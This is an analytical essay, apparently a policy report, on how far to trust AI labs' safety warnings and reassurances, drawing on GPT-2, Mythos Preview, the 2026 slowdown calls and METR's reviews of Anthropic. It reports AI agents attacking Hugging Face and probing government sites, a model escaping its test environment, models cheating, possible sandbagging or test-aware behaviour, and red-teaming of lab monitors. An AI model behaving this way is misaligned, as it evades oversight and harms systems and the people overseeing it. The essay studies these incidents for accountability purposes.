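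This doesn't show that fear of lawsuits kept OpenAI quiet. The company may have thought many of the incidents too minor to publish, or found them after its public report in August. A company already under investigation also has more reason to guard its documents than one deciding what to put in a system card. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare what AI labs disclosed before and after a change in the law, and no such comparison seems to exist yet.

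A lab that stays silent can still face legal claims, because a misleading omission can count as deception, and Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users. But it is usually easier to prove that a published statement was false than that a company should have disclosed more. Laws that require disclosure reduce the incentive to stay silent. A lab that must publish a framework and report incidents can't avoid liability by saying nothing, and SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives it less reason to fear an honest mistake.

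The duty to report is narrow, though. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident mainly if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. The state also keeps the reports out of the public record and will publish only an anonymized summary each year. The public therefore won't know which labs' assurances have failed, even if regulators do.

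## Are labs' warnings of danger discounted as much as their reassurances?

People often read AI labs' warnings as advertising or as a bid for favourable rules. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Quartz thought it also read as "a positioning statement". Such suspicion undermines a reason to believe warnings more readily than reassurances, which is that a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest. In the earlier worked example, a warning kept its full force however little the listener trusted the lab, as long as a strategic lab would never give one.

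A listener can judge whether such suspicion is reasonable by asking whether the lab gains if people believe the warning, and whether it would have said the same thing if the danger weren't real. Gain alone proves little, because people can profit from saying something true. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick probably hopes to sell you a new one, but his motive hardly matters if he picks the lock in front of you.

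### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper describing GPT-2.

Researchers disagreed about the decision. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of making its work harder to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought the advance was fairly ordinary and didn't deserve so much publicity. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, took the danger seriously and warned that such models could fill the internet with plausible text that drowned out everyone else.

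OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own replica, using an estimated $50,000 of computing. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Holding back the full model for those last few months can't have prevented much.

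OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it would review it within six months, so the later release didn't break a promise. The warning wasn't exactly false either, since OpenAI had said only that the model might be misused, but it was weak evidence of danger. A lab that wanted to look careful could have said the same about many harmless models, and few outsiders could test the full model. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell, and it gained a lot of attention shortly before it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. Readers had reason to discount the warning even if everyone at OpenAI believed it.

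### What outsiders confirmed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company gave the model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this fear-based marketing. One expert said the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves (quoted in Marcus, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose own explainer had been accused of alarmism, put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50" (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

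Some outsiders could test it. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

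The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It considers finding software flaws separately from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

The review confirmed the claim for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had seen little difference between the two models had some reason to, because several early comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

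The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But companies were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage. If they had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and found flaws at the same rate per dollar, that would explain May's figure even if the model was no better than its predecessors.

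Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library they had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Those tools may have left little to find. The review concludes that the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, which still saves people a lot of work.

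Anthropic stood to gain from being believed, because a model that writes excellent exploits is probably good at other programming that customers will pay for. But a false claim would have been risky, because dozens of engineers at other companies were about to use the model and a government institute was testing it. Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release. Its warning therefore deserved much less discounting than OpenAI's about GPT-2. It was wrong to dismiss the claims about exploits as marketing, but the evidence did not fully support the claims about finding flaws.

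### The call for a slower pace

Labs' warnings became broader during 2026. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development, but cautioned that a slowdown by one company could backfire, according to The Irish Times (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

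On 12 September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

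His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google had all endorsed a potential pause by the end of the weekend.

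David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, objected the next day. He told the labs to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026)). He also opposed replacing product liability with an approval process. In a television interview, he said of the wider alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

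Sacks and others in the administration call the labs' proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. An approval process might also cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which would burden the small company more.

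People outside the administration shared the suspicion. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Hanley and Rao want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure, but in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) they called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

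The technology investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". At the time, Anthropic was expected to file within days for a share offering that would raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also believes that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public".

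### Did the labs gain by asking to slow down?

Amodei gives the critics some support when he argues in his essay that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A lab that only wanted to protect its lead could have proposed this plan, but a lab that sincerely feared a disaster would also have good reason to propose it, because rivals are more likely to accept terms that don't hurt them. The plan is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

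The share offering is ambiguous because talk of enormous power may attract investors, but Anthropic was also about to ask them to pay for very fast growth. Its filings that autumn disclosed nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most stretching into the 2030s, according to *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026). A company with such large commitments has a lot to lose if slower development also slows its revenue. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the labs' endorsements, and the pledges worried some startup customers (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*).

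Speaking out also exposed the labs to legal action. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, and built their complaint from the companies' public statements. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The suit suggests that Amodei had a real reason to ask for a waiver before coordinating with rivals, but it doesn't rebut Sacks's point that a company needs no waiver to slow down on its own.

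The cartel charge also depends on the companies holding together. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that they could, partly because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted nothing to do with such an arrangement. If four labs agreed to hold back and Meta didn't, they would risk losing customers to Meta. A wish to freeze the leaders' advantage also can't explain why a lab that was behind would agree, although such a lab might hope to catch up while the others waited.

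How much Amodei's warning should count depends on whether he would have given it if the danger were unreal. He couldn't have invented the attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated. He had an incentive to emphasize a competitor's failure, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. In September, though, nobody could check his forecast about the next six to 12 months, so a reader could reasonably accept his account of the attack and still discount the forecast heavily.

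### A sincere speaker can still be wrong

Baker and Karpf both think that Amodei can mean what he says and also profit from it. That is quite plausible, and it removes the accusation of lying, but two reasons for caution remain.

People who found AI labs are not a random sample. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were so concerned about safety, and Olson writes that Anthropic's employees honestly believe their product could destroy humanity. People with such strong prior beliefs might see signs of catastrophe in evidence that a neutral observer would find merely worrying. A sincere lab could therefore give much the same warning whether the danger was large or moderate, in which case a listener would learn little about the size of the danger from the lab's sincerity.

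A sincere person can also choose, without noticing, the remedy that suits their company. Karpf complains that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company consistently favours rules that would give it an advantage. That is a reason to discount the remedy more than the warning, as critics often did. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but he wants the government to police the industry because he doesn't trust it to police itself. Sacks, however, rejects both the remedy and much of the alarm.

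### Does costly action restore belief?

Sacks told the labs that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it, as Constantin reports. He was in effect asking for a costly signal. OpenAI had already sent something like one. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. (AP dates the start of that pause to July.)

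OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to stop again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed training on 1 October.

The known reactions were mostly sceptical. Experts interviewed by the Russian radio station Business FM doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up, and thought the pause might be partly for publicity (BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026)). President Trump said that weekend that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Both are anecdotes, and no pollster seems to have asked people their opinion of OpenAI before and after the announcement.

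OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to want a pause. Two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the government incidents, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival labs while OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free chips to serve paying customers, so a lab short of computing power gives up less by pausing.

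Suppose the listener in the worked example is 72% confident that a lab is candid, and that after a serious incident candid labs pause 60% of the time and strategic labs 20%. Seeing a pause raises the listener's confidence to about 89%. If a shortage of chips means labs give up less by pausing, and strategic labs therefore pause 40% of the time, confidence rises only to about 79%. These figures are invented, like the others in the example, but they show why people who agree that OpenAI paused can disagree about how much credit it deserves.

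Both pauses also followed OpenAI's own failures. A company might pause after such a failure even if it thought AI was generally safe, so the pauses are fairly good evidence that OpenAI took these failures seriously, but weaker evidence that it believed the broader warnings about AI.

An individual can also send a costly signal. On 9 September, Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported the public resignation of Jacob Coxon. He was giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable startups and no longer had its products to promote. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reported that Sacks nevertheless suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

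Coxon left days before Amodei's essay appeared. The timing fits Sacks's theory, but it fits equally well if both were reacting to the same incidents that summer. A sacrifice persuades only people who believe that it was real and that the person made it independently.

Anthropic has also claimed to have made sacrifices. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. It clearly made a sacrifice when it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost a contract. Its decision to hold back its next models is a less clear example, because its shares rose on the news. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", so his support for pacing is not a promise to stop.

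### Do the critics mention broken promises?

People who dismissed the September appeal mainly pointed to what the labs stood to gain. Olson's list of reasons for the distrust includes Anthropic's share offering, the close ties between labs and safety organizations, businesses' preference for cheaper open models, and the administration's suspicion of regulatory capture. It includes no abandoned commitments, although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only seven months earlier. Karpf comes closest to citing one when he predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals "if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way".

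The people most upset by Anthropic's reversal in February were mostly safety specialists who already thought AI was dangerous, so they had no reason to reject a warning they agreed with. Those who did reject it, such as Sacks, had never shown much interest in whether Anthropic kept its promise to pause. The September debate therefore can't show much about whether reversals make labs' warnings less believable.

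The reversal gives listeners a reason to doubt that Anthropic would stay slowed down once a rival pulled ahead, but almost no reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Nobody has measured whether people discount labs' warnings more or less than their reassurances. In Washington, at least, warnings had no obvious advantage. Officials could accept a reassurance without doing anything, whereas Amodei wanted them to suspend part of antitrust law and slow an industry they saw as giving the US a lead over China, so they had more reason to look for a hidden motive in his warning. But Sacks wanted companies to be liable for the harm their products caused, rather than simply taking their word that the products were safe. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful whether or not anyone believed them.

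## Can outside checks make a distrusted lab's claims believable?

A lab that people don't trust can show its evidence to independent evaluators, which are outside organizations that test models or review safety claims. One of them, METR, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment during that period.

| METR's review | What METR saw beyond the public report | What readers couldn't see |
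|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, an internal critique of it, test samples, interviews | Some technical details, and Anthropic's answers to a checklist |
| March 2026 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of the report |
| May 2026 | Additional private material | The private material |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Whatever the public report left out (Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review) |
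| November 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November, METR had by far its deepest access but could show readers the smallest part of what it relied on.

### The first four reviews

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that help bring about a later catastrophe. Its three main reasons were that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably cover its tracks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated the evidence and the reasoning for each of these separately.

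They agreed with the first reason and mostly agreed with the other two. Their main objection was that a model might act on a bad goal almost automatically, without stating the goal in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find it. They thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and accepted that the risk was very low.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime. METR also found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its verdict covered how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had removed there.

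METR had also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The checklist answers stayed private, but asking for them was still useful because a false answer to a direct question is harder to defend than a vague sentence in a report. It is a lie, and any employee who knows the truth can expose it. METR acknowledged, though, that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

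METR reached a similar verdict in March 2026 on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It called the risk very low but not negligible, and thought several supporting claims were weak. It said the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized them as tests, and that Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, but it exists only for released models.

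By May METR was much more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and create much of the same danger, before automating it completely.

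METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. A reader who distrusted Anthropic could therefore accept the conclusion based on METR's evidence while rejecting Anthropic's argument. None of METR's listed objections concerned the pause commitment that Anthropic had dropped in February.

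For both the March and May reviews, METR published one document on the report it first received and another on a revised version, and told readers to prefer the first. This is good practice, because otherwise a lab could submit a weak argument, let the evaluator repair it, and take credit for the result. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the private evidence it shared for the May review.

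The fourth review, by Jurkovic and colleagues in October, was lighter and covered the misalignment section of the August risk report. They made small wording changes after Anthropic commented on a draft. Anthropic could have blocked the review but didn't.

### The November review and the factor of two

On 5 November METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, along with its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for just over eleven weeks. METR studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free credit for using its models.

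METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

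Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

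Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold that depends on AI doubling the rate of progress, so METR also had to estimate AI's share of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level, just short of the threshold; if the rate has tripled, the figure is 2.6 times.

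These figures are from October, while the August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the point of serious danger so that it has time to prepare.

The public report put the speed-up from AI below two, but readers would not have guessed from it how close to two Anthropic's private estimate was. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because a 1.5% gap is trivial when reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores differ by a factor of more than two.

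The public knows about the discrepancy only because an outsider read both versions. When Axios covered the August report, it could tell its readers that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration and had an internal model, "Model 2", that seemed more powerful than any it had released. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the missing context by testing Model 2, since the company didn't plan to release it.

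On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. In its amended S-1 (the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public), it said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. The company therefore didn't have to concede that METR was right about July's models.

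It isn't clear whether the review influenced the filing. The filing probably deserves more weight than a blog post, because misleading investors can bring lawsuits and penalties. But a company selling shares may be happy to tell investors that it is speeding up.

### Access without a veto

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving the employee-like access Amodei had promised in September. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what evaluators publish. It can remove information only in set categories, and METR is free to comment on the removals.

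Giving up the veto matters most when readers don't know how many reviews a lab has commissioned. Suppose an evaluator endorses 90% of true reassurances and 20% of false ones. In the earlier example, readers were justified in having 73% belief in a claim of "safe" from a lab that had broken one promise. This evaluator's endorsement would raise that to 92%. Now suppose the lab hires three such evaluators, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only a favourable review. At least one would endorse a false reassurance 49% of the time, so the published endorsement would raise belief only to 85%.

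A lab can't hide an unfavorable review if every evaluator is free to publish. Hiding one is also harder if the lab announces whom it has hired, because people will ask about a missing review. Anthropic has named two other evaluators, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several more.

The right to redact was the more serious limit, because in November Anthropic used it to keep most of the key evidence from competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant, as well as METR's honesty in reporting that the evidence exists.

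The conflict between secrecy and proof is unusually hard to avoid for this risk. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research would show which tasks it speeds up and by how much, information that would be very useful to a competitor. In October 2025, by contrast, METR could say that readers lost little through the redactions. A rule that limits redactions to commercially sensitive information will therefore protect readers well on some questions, but hardly at all on whether AI is speeding up research.

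Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

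Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason for not publishing something is not a reason to refuse to show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's explanation reinforced the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair, because publishing methods that speed up every lab could also make the public less safe. But it doesn't affect his main point, since White's letter explained why Anthropic wouldn't release the evidence to everyone but not why a few people couldn't read it privately.

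### How independent is METR?

If readers have to trust METR, its ties to Anthropic matter. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No" and calls the comparison absurd. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can remove METR's staff at any time.

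Gyges's other objections concern METR itself. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens that Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars.

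The argument about funding is weaker. METR grew out of an organization funded by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

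METR is open about much of this. It states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. In August 2026, METR announced in *Updates*, a dated list of its work, that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money, METR is unlikely to soften a verdict to keep its free tokens. But it can't buy access to Anthropic's internal data, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

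Even when a conflict of interest is disclosed, readers have to work out how much to discount the evaluator's findings. METR's verdicts help a little. It agreed that the risk was low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, but if the risk really was low, a strict evaluator would have agreed just as a friendly one would. METR's criticisms are more revealing, because a purely friendly evaluator is unlikely to have written that a report failed to support its own conclusion, or to have corrected Anthropic's wording on the factor of two a few weeks before the company expected to sell shares. Gyges wrote in September, before that correction.

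Even a reader who is suspicious of METR should give its endorsements some weight. If they think the evaluator in the last example is equally likely to be independent or to endorse anything, an endorsement should still raise their belief from 73% to about 81%.

Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the autumn assessment. In September the company also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Even a fully independent review can establish only what the evidence shows, and it can't make a lab keep a promise to act on the result.

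*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had not meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. The earlier statement doesn't rebut this accusation because it was about early pilot projects, but it suggests that METR had been careful not to oversell its role.

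The closest thing to a reply came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views and didn't mention Gyges. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. They could also see which evaluators did good work, making it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one.

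Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of how AI agents behaved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident, although it didn't publish its prompts or code. The November assessment, which came six weeks after the essay, fell well short, and METR could do little about that except tell readers.

### What other labs offer

METR has used similar methods at OpenAI. When it tested GPT-5 before release in 2025, it had another AI model read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped the evaluators conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of it cheating. OpenAI also filled in an assurance checklist, and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

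In early 2026 METR ran a joint pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents working inside the labs might operate outside the labs' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers had more information to judge by than in November, even though the access was probably shallower. A joint assessment also makes it easier to notice when one lab is less forthcoming than the others.

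OpenAI has taken a different approach with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries with dangerous machinery have relied on them for decades. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described introducing safety cases for its models and requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

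A safety case is useful mainly because it commits a lab to definite premises. A critic can then damage the case by showing that a premise is false or doesn't support the conclusion, without questioning anyone's motives. METR could review Anthropic's 2025 report claim by claim because Anthropic had laid it out much like this. But the lab still writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so readers have about as much reason to discount a safety case that no outsider has examined as any other reassurance.

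Cotra doubts that verification should be the first priority. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A lab could pass an audit of its safety case because the auditor had no better method than the lab. Cotra would rather have evaluators do their own research on the open questions and publish what they find.

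### What would convince a sceptic?

Some outside evidence requires almost no trust in the lab. METR lists two exercises in which evaluators tried to defeat a lab's monitoring of its own AI agents and found new weaknesses. One METR employee spent three weeks on this at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI.

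A successful attack on a safeguard is convincing evidence of a flaw because the lab had reason to want the attack to fail. A failed attack is less convincing evidence that the safeguard works. If two people find no way past a monitor in three weeks, a large group of AI agents with more time might still find one. A sceptic would also want to know how much the lab had told the attackers about the system.

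When the evidence is a measurement instead of an attack, it helps if people with no stake in the lab can repeat the work. Anyone can do this for a model with public weights. For a secret model, the best substitute is a second expert, not chosen by the lab, who sees the same private evidence. The expert would only need to confirm that METR had described the evidence fairly and interpreted it reasonably, which wouldn't require publishing any secrets. A parliamentary committee with a confidential copy of the November report could appoint such an expert. Accenture and SecureBio could do part of the job, but Anthropic chose them.

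Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also commission a second opinion, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August report. The trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so a determined sceptic would trust its choice of reviewer only slightly more than the company's.

A lab can't withdraw access that the law requires. The FDA gets patients' data because a drug company can't sell a new drug without the agency's approval, and Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. Until then, a lab can end its arrangement with an evaluator if it loses patience. An evaluator that can criticize a lab and still be invited back is more believable when it agrees with the lab, so it matters whether METR keeps its access now that it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.
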